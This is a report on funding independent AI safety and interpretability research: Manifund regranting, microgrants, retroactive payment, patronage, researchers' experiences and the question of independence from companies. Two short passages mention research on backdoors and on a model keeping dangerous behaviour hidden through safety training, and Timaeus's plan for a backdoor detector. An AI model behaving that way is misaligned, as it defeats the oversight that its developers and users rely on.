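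Donors who own shares in an AI company also have an interest in what some independent researchers find. A funder with Anthropic shares might pay a researcher to rerun Anthropic's J-lens experiments on open models, and the researcher might conclude that the method works less well than the company thinks. The Alignment Project faces a similar problem because OpenAI has provided £5.6 million of its £27 million. OpenAI says its money does not influence how the project chooses grants. The S-process lets donors leave the choice of grants to an evaluator with no stake in the company whose shares they own, but it doesn't require this.

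The new donors may arrive too late for researchers who need money now. If Lightcone Commons keeps to its timetable, someone who applies in December 2026 will have missed the January round and will hear back in about late April 2027. Some of Anthropic's staff may have only just become free to sell their shares by then.

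## Regranting, crowdfunding and patronage

Researchers who can't wait until April can post a proposal on the website Manifund, which is open to anyone and where a single donor, rather than a panel, can fund it. Joseph Bloom and Bryce Meyer raised money there for their interpretability work. Many of the donors are regrantors, who use their own judgement to spend a budget that Manifund gives them. Manifund says the money can reach a researcher's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends a grant.

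### How a proposal becomes a grant

On Manifund, a researcher publishes a proposal that covers the aims, the budget, the team's record, any other funding and the most likely reasons for failure, and sets a funding goal, a minimum and a closing date. Donors then make public pledges, often with their reasons. If the pledges don't reach the minimum by the closing date, the donors get their money back. If they do, the researcher signs a grant agreement, and Manifund approves the project and sends the money. Progress reports go on the same public page.

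It is hard to set a project's minimum funding goal. One applicant on Manifund wanted $110,000 for a year-long interpretability post at MIT and chose a minimum of $55,000, enough for the first six months. A higher minimum increases the risk of getting nothing, while a lower one can leave a researcher with too little money to do the work. This happened to a project on steering language models with data from brain-computer interfaces, which received $15,000 from the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch. Its leader later told him that she had not raised enough to start and that the money was still in her account.

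Manifund is a registered charity and acts as fiscal sponsor for the people it funds, so donors can support them from a donor-advised fund. It also handles the paperwork and payments. It asks those who fund its regranting to add 5 per cent for its running costs.

Most regrantors have other jobs, many of them in AI safety. Manifund looks for people who have good judgement, can spare about five hours a month, and know researchers whom other funders may have missed. It argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. By then the professional has already funded the obvious projects, while a new regrantor can start with the best unfunded researcher they know.

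That is less helpful to a researcher no regrantor knows. Manifund has said it would rather see Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher and regrantor, fund people he has mentored at MATS than MATS itself, because those people have less money and are less visible. Personal ties also create conflicts of interest. Abramovitch gave $20,000 to a project on AI and animals when he was on its board and had helped write the proposal. He disclosed both facts alongside the grant, so other donors could at least take them into account.

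By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The average grant was about $15,400, or roughly three months of funding at the $5,000 a month used in the earlier budget. Little of the recent money went to interpretability. Seven of the 146 grants made between April 2025 and June 2026 have interpretability, SAE Lens or TransformerLens in their titles, and these total about $35,000 out of $2.0 million. Titles probably miss some relevant work, but none of the eight projects that received the most money is an interpretability project. Those eight, which include a feature film and a blogging fellowship, received more than half the money.

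Regrantors distribute money provided by larger donors, so most of this funding is not crowdfunding in the usual sense. The top eight projects raised $1.24 million on the site, including $1.11 million from regrantors. Most of the remaining money went to one organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure. The ranking favours projects that regrantors like, so these figures overstate regrantors' share of donations across the site.

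### Two grants from July 2023

Abramovitch, who ran a cryptocurrency fund, spent half his budget on a $25,000 grant to Bloom in July 2023. Bloom had been an independent researcher for about six months, and Abramovitch relied largely on other people's opinions of him. Neel Nanda had made Bloom his top choice in another funding network, and Anthropic had listed Bloom's work in one of its updates. Bloom also helped maintain TransformerLens and taught on a training programme. Abramovitch mainly worried that someone so early in his career might do better in a team with a mentor.

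Bloom replied that he planned to look for a mentor, and that Google DeepMind had recently interviewed and rejected him. One respected researcher had told him he might be learning more alone than he would in an organisation, though he knew Nanda disagreed.

A second donor, Dylan, gave another $25,000. This was almost certainly Dylan Mavrides, who gave $25,000 of his own money to bring a project up to its minimum funding, according to Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*.

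Bloom and a collaborator, Jay Bailey, spent the first three months of the research on a small model that moves around a grid, and several of their attempts to find circuits failed. They eventually published a post on how the model represents its goals. Bloom then co-wrote another on how a language model represents spelling. When he deleted a letter from the model's representation of a word, the model tended to name a later letter from the same word instead, so finding a concept inside the model had not let him predict the effect of changing it. Neither post was popular, and Bloom reported that he couldn't claim to have "moved the needle" on interpretability.

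Bloom then asked both funders whether he could switch to sparse autoencoders, and they agreed. Nanda became his mentor through MATS, and another funder, Lightspeed, supported him for six more months. Bloom released a set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small with their training code, and later released SAE Lens. He now leads work on model transparency at UK AISI.

The grant's best-known result therefore came from work that Bloom had not proposed. If the funders had held him to his plan, they might have got more posts about the grid model instead. But by then he had a mentor, which Abramovitch had thought he needed, so his success is weak evidence of what a researcher can do without one.

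The other grant was $2,500 for Neuronpedia from Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund. Johnny Lin had already built a working version of the site, which was then a game about describing neurons, and Chen meant the grant as payment for that work. He estimated that three or four weeks of programming of this quality would normally cost $10,000 to $20,000. Chen was confident that he could judge a web application but had little idea whether this one would help AI safety. A commenter doubted that it would and asked why a language model couldn't describe the neurons itself. The exchange is on the Manifund page *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*.

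Manifund now lists this grant, Neuronpedia's first funding, among its best, and Chen deserves credit for spotting the project early. Another funder soon approved $25,000, ten times as much. In a forum post for Neuronpedia, Lin later warned that a three-month grant was about to run out and that he had already spent his own money on servers. By 9 February 2024 he had used up all his grants and was paying for everything from his savings while working more than 70 hours a week. He was asking for $250,000 to cover a year, including $90,000 he expected to pay in taxes. The Long-Term Future Fund then provided funding.

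### A bet on one person

Abramovitch also backed a researcher with less public work to judge. In *Exploring feature interactions in transformer LLMs through sparse autoencoders*, Kunvar Thaman asked for $15,000 to look for circuits made of autoencoder features. He wanted a method that would work better than ACDC on large models, and planned to switch off features in one layer and see which features changed in the next. He also wanted to know whether a model trained on part of a dataset learns a subset of the features it would learn from the whole dataset.

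Abramovitch gave $8,500 in late 2023 for computing and a very small salary. It was the only donation the project received. He knew Thaman personally, thought he was very smart and doubted that other funders would notice. But he also wrote that independent alignment work without mentorship "doesn't have a fantastic track record". He expected the grant to help Thaman get into MATS or a similar programme.

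About two years later, the project's page still listed the grant as active and had no report of results. Thaman may have published the work elsewhere or used what he learned in another project. Without a report, other donors can't learn much from the grant.

When Abramovitch gave $9,999 to Apollo Research, he wrote on Manifund that donors should be wary of funding independent researchers, with rare exceptions, until organisations like Apollo were fully funded. He made exceptions for Bloom and Thaman because he trusted his judgement of people, and he acknowledged that he often couldn't judge the research.

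### The 53-fold return on Timaeus

Manifund's strongest claim for regranting is about Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues posted a proposal on Manifund for a six-month test of this research approach. They thought networks might learn in abrupt stages, called phase transitions, and hoped to detect these with singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics. They promised papers on two kinds of network in which researchers had already found structure, and a confidential assessment of whether the work could make AI systems more capable.

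Four regrantors gave about $143,000 for Hoogland's research. Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS and knew his work. Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd added money because Hubinger had endorsed it, according to Manifund. Abramovitch, the fourth, wrote that he didn't know the merits of singular learning theory and was "not equipped to judge". The four grants therefore don't reflect four independent judgments of the research.

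Timaeus later merged with Resolution, and the merged organisation received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest AI safety grant. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* credits Timaeus with 20 per cent of that sum and divides it by everything the group raised in 2023:

return = (0.20 × $160,000,000) / $599,700 ≈ 53

At that rate, the original $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has budgeted for regranting in total. Manifund repeats the figure in a fundraising appeal for its 2026 programme.

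The method comes from start-up investing. If an investor pays $100,000 for a tenth of a company, that values the company at $1 million. If later investors pay $10 million for another tenth, they value it at $100 million. The valuation and the amount invested both grew by a factor of 100, but the factors match only because both rounds sold the same share. Timaeus sold no shares, so Manifund has to assume that Timaeus gave away a constant share of its future impact each year, which nobody can check.

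The 20 per cent is also a guess, though Manifund calls it conservative. At 10 per cent, the regrants would be worth $3.8 million, less than the cost of the whole programme. They are worth at least that cost only if Timaeus deserves at least 13.6 per cent of the credit for the $160 million. Manifund also chose this example after seeing how its grants had turned out, and the best of 201 projects will usually look impressive.

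Even a better calculation would measure fundraising, which is a poor guide to research quality. Funders award grants for what they hope a team will do next, and a team can attract money because it has a good reputation, capable managers or a fashionable subject. Earlier grants can also attract later ones. Manifund says that public comments from Hubinger and Kidd probably helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If later funders relied on those comments, their decisions don't independently confirm that Hubinger and Kidd were right.

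In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, written for Manifund, Jesse Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its later funding without the regrants. Hoogland told him that the early money let the team start months sooner and that its public backers helped with other funders. These benefits are more plausible than a 53-fold return, and they are valuable to researchers without savings.

Hoogland's reports give more direct evidence about the research. He called the first project a major success. The team had written papers on both kinds of network but had not finished the promised analysis. For a second project, Timaeus asked for $670,000 and raised $80,680 on Manifund. Grants from outside Manifund, including two from Open Philanthropy totaling $1,557,000, paid for the rest of its work.

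The second project had four parts. The first, on telling whether a model has memorised a test or understands it, produced no paper of its own, although some of its ideas went into a later one. The second was a detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Timaeus didn't build one, but researchers elsewhere completed a similar project with a closely related method. The third led to a position paper and to research published at ICML 2026. The team never did the fourth, on attacks that use many examples in a prompt, though it studied related questions.

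Hoogland gave this account on Manifund in August 2026, more than a year after the funded work had stopped. It includes some successes, some abandoned plans and an idea that proved useful to others. Independent tests would be better evidence of how good the group's methods are than either the report or the $160 million.

### Small grants in days

By 2026 researchers had several quick ways to ask for smaller sums. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, asked Manifund for help with payments and launched a microgrants programme the same day. He soon made ten grants of $10,000 each, mostly for technical AI safety. He wanted ambitious ideas that other funders might hesitate to support, and said he was tired of the language of academic grant applications. Manifund treats the programme as a trial of self-funded regranting, in which people such as AI company employees give away their own money and Manifund handles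 the administration.

Matt Brooks, Anton Makiievskyi and Melissa Samworth organised a larger round, worth $1 million, through grantmaking.ai. They thought existing funders paid least attention to small grants, so they planned a public collection of AI safety projects that listed each project's funding needs, endorsements and track record. Applicants could import a Manifund proposal with one click, but the first reviewers, Kidd, Abramovitch and Gavin Leech, were all Manifund regrantors. A researcher they had already passed over on Manifund would have been showing them the same proposal again.

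Manifund also recommends BlueDot's Rapid Grants for their speed.

A quick grant can be very useful for a first experiment. Gao's $10,000 would cover all the computing and API use in the earlier six-month budget nearly three times over, but only two months of living costs. A researcher spending at that budget's rate would need seven such grants a year, and would have to find time to apply for each.

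### Payment after the work

With retroactive funding, a donor pays for research after it is done, judging it by its results. The donor doesn't have to predict whether a project will succeed, but the researcher has to cover the costs until then without knowing whether anyone will pay for the work.

In *Funding for developing new "substrate-flexible risk" threat model*, Matthew Farr asked for $10,920 to $21,840 for a year of research at one or two days a week. Both figures work out at $210 a day, a slightly lower rate than the $5,000 a month in the earlier budget. He had argued that interpretability depends on assumptions about AI systems that may not hold for future ones. Conferences had accepted two versions of the paper, and BlueDot had added it to a course. Despite this and a year of self-funded work, he had received no offers as of early February 2026, six weeks before the deadline, though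 donors may have come forward later.

Chen had a harder case in 2023, when Chris Leong asked to be paid for a LessWrong post about simple approaches to AI alignment. Chen liked the idea of retroactive funding more than almost anyone he knew, but he couldn't tell whether this post was worth $100, $1,000 or $10,000. His best evidence was its high karma and Bloom's engagement with it. He offered $100. Bloom then commented that the field wasn't short of ambitious, optimistic people and that he doubted such posts would lead to more good research.

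Leong, in *Retroactive funding for Don't Dismiss Simple Alignment Approaches*, also worked out how large the payments would have to be. If a post takes a day to write and has a one in five chance of success, each success must earn about a working week's pay to cover the failures:

payment needed = cost of an attempt / chance of success

By the same rule, a six-month project that costs $33,624 and has a one-in-five chance of success would need a payment of $168,120. The researcher would still only break even on average, and would lose the full cost four times out of five, which few people can afford more than once. Leong also warned against basing payments on upvotes, because authors would write to win votes and some people would manipulate the voting.

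Researchers with good contacts may not have to risk their own money. In *Exploring novel research directions in prosaic AI alignment*, Lawrence Chan wrote that he was paying for his research himself and hoped to get retroactive funding if it went well. Chan had co-written the grokking paper, and both Nanda and Hubinger endorsed his proposal. Abramovitch then funded him in advance, giving him the last $4,800 he needed.

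Impact certificates are an attempt to pass the risk to investors. An investor pays for part of a project at the start and receives the same part of any prize that it later wins. Suppose an investor pays $10,000 for half of a project with a one in four chance of a prize. For the investor to break even on average, the prize must be $80,000:

0.25 × 0.50 × $80,000 = $10,000

The researcher keeps the $10,000 even if the project fails. But nobody will invest without confidence that a funder will later pay large enough prizes, and so far the prizes have been small. In the first round, 20 forecasting projects shared $30,000, an average of $1,500 each, according to Manifund. Manifund's *OpenPhil Grant Application* says the site began in January 2023 as a market for impact certificates and had turned to regranting by that May. Manifund's *What happened to impact markets* describes a later conference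 where nobody signed up for the author's proposed session on the future of impact markets, although several well-known supporters of the idea attended the conference.

### Small donors and monthly patrons

Patronage pays for a person's continuing work, usually every month. Supporters can subscribe to a person's work on Patreon, and GitHub Sponsors offers something similar for open-source developers. Andy Matuschak has used Patreon to fund some of his independent research on tools for learning and thinking, and has written publicly about doing so. His subject may have a wider audience than interpretability, since many people want to remember more of what they read.

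An interpretability researcher whose patrons each gave $10 a month would need 500 of them to bring in $5,000, before fees and tax. The donation records of four fundraisers on Manifund show how little small donors gave to work of this kind:

| Fundraiser | Total raised | From gifts of $1,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's independent research | $51,400 | $1,400 |
| Timaeus, first project | $144,650 | $1,500 |
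| Timaeus, second project | $80,680 | $680 |
| Thaman's autoencoder project | $8,500 | $0 |

Small gifts made up $3,580 of $285,230, or 1.3 per cent. Bloom's $1,400 came from six gifts and would have paid for about eight days at $5,000 a month. People might give more to a researcher they follow every month than to a project that already has large donors, so patronage may be able to raise more than these records show, but it would have to raise many times more to replace a grant.

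People who maintain software have a better case for asking their users for money, because those users can see what they are paying for. Yet when Meyer needed money in 2025 to keep working on TransformerLens, Nanda, Kidd and Chen gave about $18,000 from their regranting budgets.

A single wealthy patron may be easier to find than 500 subscribers. After Bloom's first grant, Abramovitch told him to get in touch if he ever needed more money and promised to make sure he got it. Such a promise could free a researcher from writing applications, but the funding depends on one person's wealth and continued interest. Leong's previous grant had come from a cryptocurrency fund that later collapsed, and he worried that he might have to repay it.

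### Whether donors reward what is easy to judge

A project can be easy for outsiders to understand and still rest on poor experiments. Chen funded Neuronpedia partly because the website was polished, and Leong partly because the post was popular. Abramovitch relied on endorsements and on his impressions from conversation. Donors who can't evaluate the research directly can reasonably rely on such signals, and Neuronpedia and Bloom both turned out well. But a careful study that found nothing would have no attractive website and few upvotes, and might not interest an endorser either.

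Expert donors can correct for this. Hoogland recommended an interpretability project by Sandy, a former Timaeus engineer in Australia, to the donor JueYan Zhang, who funded it. The project intervenes during training to try to control where a model stores particular concepts. Its first results had received very little attention, and Hoogland worried that the next ones would too, because Sandy was far from the main AI safety centres. He also criticised the plan in detail, as a peer reviewer would. He thought Sandy might move to large language models too soon, before trying simpler interventions on small ones, and suggested dropping the last stage if necessary. Hoogland disclosed that he had once employed Sandy, and without that connection he might not have read the proposal so closely.

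These examples are too few to show whether Manifund's donors generally prefer attractive projects to sound ones. Someone could test this by collecting every interpretability proposal posted in one year, including those that raised nothing. Researchers who didn't know the authors or the sums raised could then rerun the experiments and compare the results with simple baselines. Manifund is unusually suitable for this because proposals are public before anyone knows how the projects will turn out. The evaluators would have to contact grantees whose pages contain no results, such as Thaman, and find out what the unfunded applicants did.

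## What independent researchers and their critics report

Grant records and donation pages show who received money, but rarely how long a researcher worked unpaid before the first grant or why some people stopped applying. Researchers' own accounts can provide this information, although most come from AI alignment in general and few from interpretability.

### Wentworth's terms and today's

The most encouraging account is John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, from 2021. Wentworth, then 29, wrote that he set his own research agenda and would make about $90,000 that year. Each grant application took him about a day, and he usually got a decision in about a month. His main funder, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), was complaining that it had too few good projects to fund.

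A day was enough for the application because most of the work came earlier. According to Wentworth, one of the fund's managers looked for an application that clearly showed a grasp of the problem, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or public writing that showed the same grasp. Few applications clearly showed that grasp, and newcomers seldom have such a reference. Wentworth therefore expected most applicants to spend time reading, working out a strategy and defending it in forum posts before they applied.

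He had left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant about a year later. That year would have cost $60,000 at the $5,000 a month used in the earlier budget. He thought someone with his background who knew from the start what they wanted to do would need only a few months. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* (2022) is more pessimistic, saying that people must study for a long time before they are good enough to get a grant, and that independent research then depends on a "patchwork of grants".

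Wentworth's income was probably unusual too. By one count, the LTFF's median AI safety grant in 2022 was $19,000, although a grant may cover only a few months and one person can receive several grants.

In July 2023, Wentworth reported in *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* that within a month or two, funders had gone from having too few projects to having too little money. The LTFF, which was paying for his work at the time, could no longer afford all the grants it wanted to make. He didn't know whether the shortage would last.

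By 2026 more money was available, but the LTFF was closing. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that the field now lacks people to assess applications. A commenter disagreed and offered to name five organisations that could absorb an extra $10 million. If the commenter is right, a funder with little time can easily give to organisations instead of reading applications from individuals.

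Applying to Lightcone Commons may be no harder than applying was for Wentworth, but its timetable means a longer wait for an answer. *Uncommon career advice* still argues for fixed rounds. A fund without deadlines can keep an applicant waiting in case a better proposal or more money turns up. If a fund closed each round on a set date and published the total requested and the total available, rejected applicants could tell whether money had been short. A fixed date also lets researchers plan, but only those with savings can afford to wait for it.

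### Someone who stopped

rmoehn (2020), in *I'm leaving AI alignment*, describes a four-year attempt that ended without a job or a grant. He lived in Kagoshima, in southern Japan, and had a bachelor's degree in computer science. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. The LTFF and another fund then turned him down, only a few months after the LTFF had given Wentworth his first grant. Outside funding had covered less than a fifth of the four years, and for much of the rest he supported himself with part-time work.

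He settled on $5,000 a month, which he thought would sound high to a student and low to a software developer. He had to pay his own social insurance, take time off to do his accounts and taxes, and save for periods without funding. In the United States, a self-employed researcher usually has to arrange health insurance as well.

Living far from other researchers made funding harder to get. He rarely met anyone who could vouch for him, and felt he had neither the time nor the money for most conferences. AI Safety Camp accepted him for its 2020 programme in Toronto and chose his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find money to support himself while it ran. For family reasons, he didn't want to move to a research hub. A researcher who did want to move abroad might need a visa, and a personal grant doesn't come with an employer to sponsor one.

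rmoehn blamed nobody but himself. He had jumped between topics and started from scratch each time, and he thought he should have learned the basics of machine learning before trying to produce results. In a note added nine months later, he was less sure about this. Projects might have been a fine way to learn if he had kept to one area.

He also missed having a clear sign of progress. He could tell when software worked, but research, he said, "always leaves me full of doubt" about whether it is useful. More feedback would have helped, but getting it required time and contacts, and he needed funding for both.

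rmoehn's account shows how a lack of money, contacts and feedback can each make the others worse. It can't show which of them mattered most, even in his own case, or how many people stop for the same reasons. Most people who give up probably never write about it. A survey could find out how common these problems are if it separated unaffiliated researchers from everyone else and included people who had left. MATS's 2024 alumni survey did count independent researchers separately, but only among people who had already been through a selective fellowship.

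Experienced researchers also have gaps between jobs and grants. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, closed Abram Demski's research team in 2024. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, he writes that the discussions leading up to the closure, and then grant and job applications, took up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had been without a job for a little over a month and had no funding when he set up a Patreon page, which he didn't expect to become his main income.

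Gaps like this can also ruin a career outside research. One researcher gave the example of someone who leaves a job, studies for a year and then spends a year on a funded project. After two years away, that person may be unable to return to their old profession and has no promise of funding for a second project.

Friends sometimes fill funding gaps privately. A donor commenting on *Consider giving money to people, not projects* had given thousands of dollars at a time to friends who were short of money while doing important work. The donor advised others to make gifts, not loans, and to tell nobody, and said a strong majority of the recipients later won large grants or contracts from respected organisations. Unknown researchers without well-off friends can't count on such help. Grant records also leave out these gifts, so some researchers who seem to have managed on one small grant may have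 had private support as well.

### Working without colleagues

An independent researcher in London spent nine months learning the necessary skills and then a few months on research, and came close to getting jobs at local organisations. They found it hard to know whether to keep going with an idea, because each one took so long to test and they had nobody more experienced to comment on it. They proposed that independents in the city share a workspace and exchange regular feedback.

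When making decisions, another independent researcher imagined colleagues called "the engineer", "the scientist", "the manager" and "the outsider", and wrote notes of their meetings. GPT-4 sometimes played one of them. The outsider was meant to question the project as someone with no stake in it might. This may help a researcher notice a neglected objection, but imaginary colleagues add no knowledge beyond the researcher's own, and language models are often wrong about which faults matter, as Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewers were.

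The same researcher recommended helping to maintain open-source software such as TransformerLens. This work brings newcomers into contact with experienced engineers. Good engineers are easier to find than research mentors and can correct faulty code, but they may not notice that an experiment addresses the wrong question.

Organisations that supported independent researchers have also had money troubles. AI Safety Support offered fiscal sponsorship and free health coaching, among other services, until it shut down. One person who followed its work said it closed only because it lacked funding.

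### The dispute over mentors

Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, argued for caution about independent research while taking a break from his doctorate to do AI safety research. He saw an apparent paradox in that people who can set a good research agenda can often get a job, while those who can't are unlikely to do good research alone.

Hobbhahn thought independent work still made sense in many situations. A doctoral student might do a short project outside their main subject, or someone might have an agenda that no existing group was pursuing (his examples were Wentworth and Neel Nanda). Others might want part-time work or be unable to find a job. But if a mentored programme matched someone's interests, he thought joining it was almost certainly better than working alone.

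He guessed that in a typical failed solo project, the researcher meets unexpected obstacles, narrows the question repeatedly, and publishes an unfinished piece when the grant runs out. He advised people to avoid this by writing a two- or three-page plan, showing it to a senior researcher before starting, and committing to publish the result even if nothing worked.

After starting Apollo, Hobbhahn became more negative about independent research, calling it a temporary solution for a small group of people because hardly anyone with a family or an established career would take the risk. He guessed that there were between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places in AI safety organisations. He was arguing for more organisations and admitted he was biased. If his guess is even roughly right, many people who could do good research won't find a job, which weakens the first half of his paradox.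 Google DeepMind rejected Joseph Bloom, who went on to lead a team at UK AISI.

A commenter on *Consider giving money to people, not projects* disagreed with another reader's claim that most people do worse research when they are independent. The commenter said that most of the best work seemed to come from independent researchers and very small organisations, and gave the examples of Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, describing them as being like teams of three or four people.

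Those examples are better evidence for small teams than for working alone, because staff at both organisations can criticise one another's work. Most of the successful independents in interpretability also had mentors or institutional help. A long list of good independent work wouldn't show how likely an independent researcher is to succeed. If independents outnumbered employees ten to one, they could produce most of the best papers even if each was less likely to succeed.

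The two sides agree more than they seem to. The commenter accepts that many independents get nowhere and that organisations get more reliable output from the people they hire. Hobbhahn says that some people excel alone while others get nearly nothing out of it. Suppose that each of 20 independents has a 5 per cent chance of an important result. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

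A donor who cares only about important results might reasonably fund all 20 researchers. Each researcher still has a 95 per cent chance of not producing one, so Hobbhahn's advice to find a mentor could be right for all of them.

### Whether companies change what people work on

The commenter also claims that working at AI companies has led many people to give up alignment for capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. The comment gives one example, a promising researcher who joined a company and was writing a document to persuade colleagues about which research was important. Writing it took time away from the researcher's earlier work, but it wasn't capabilities research.

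Others explain how such a change could happen. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that managers can tell employees to do work they never signed up for and dismiss them if they refuse. According to *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy*, the pressure can be less direct, because companies have commercial reasons to favour safety research that also improves their products. Interpretability is vulnerable to this because a method that explains why a model fails may also help engineers improve it.

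Several independent researchers continued to work on interpretability after joining a company. Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Tom Lieberum, for example, went on to work on Gemma Scope at Google DeepMind. But such cases are easier to find, because people who stay in interpretability keep publishing, while those who move to confidential product work may stop. A fair test would follow everyone who left independent research for a company in a given year and classify what they did next. Reviewers might disagree on the classifications because, as *What just happened?* (2026) argues, it is hard to separate work that specifically advances alignment from work with other aims.

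### Independence from companies and from funders

Company researchers also study products that their employer sells. In *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, Moller points out that Anthropic's post about emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a "Try Claude" button at the top. Moller is concerned that commercial interest affects which questions researchers ask and how they present the answers, but doesn't accuse the company of making up results. In Moller's example, Anthropic showed that a model can keep dangerous behaviour hidden throughout safety training, then published a way to detect it from the model's internals. Both findings may be correct, but together they suggest that Anthropic is the right company to manage the danger.

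Moller has an interest too, as the founder of a publication about who gets to explain AI. The essay also doesn't compare papers by companies and independents to see who is more willing to report bad news. Anthropic's J-lens paper did report some bad news about Claude's behaviour, and Nanda, an employee of a rival company, questioned how to interpret it. Competition between companies can therefore provide some of the criticism that people hope to get from independents.

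Independent researchers have no employer to protect, but they can't inspect closed models, where such claims most need checking. Moller cites a 2023 report on outside access to AI models and describes researchers giving up questions that require access to a model's internals. If they study an open model instead and publish a result that a company dislikes, the company can reply that its own model is different.

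Grant-supported researchers also have to please their funders. By one count, Open Philanthropy spent over $70 million on AI safety grants in 2022 and the LTFF about $5 million. Moskovitz and Tallinn still provide much of the money. Transformer writes of the field's "ideological island", and *What just happened?* blames an "extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people" for some of the alignment community's failures. Such fear is hard to measure because the people who feel it have a reason not to speak up.

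New funding may not add much diversity of opinion to the field. One forum writer expects donations from Anthropic's staff to go overwhelmingly to technical safety work, and warns against letting one company's view of AI safety become the whole field's. Such donations could raise interpretability researchers' incomes but make them less independent of the company.

Funders have less day-to-day control than managers. Bloom's donors let him change subject halfway through, and few funders would tell a researcher which experiment to run. Their influence comes when the grant is up for renewal. A researcher on a six-month grant has to start thinking about the next application within a few months, and may avoid a project that the likely funders would dislike.

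Savings or an unrelated job make researchers less exposed to gaps in pay and less dependent on satisfying funders. One researcher did alignment work as a hobby while holding an ordinary job in industry, and left that job only after securing another source of income. The researcher warned, however, that some jobs take up all of a person's time or energy.
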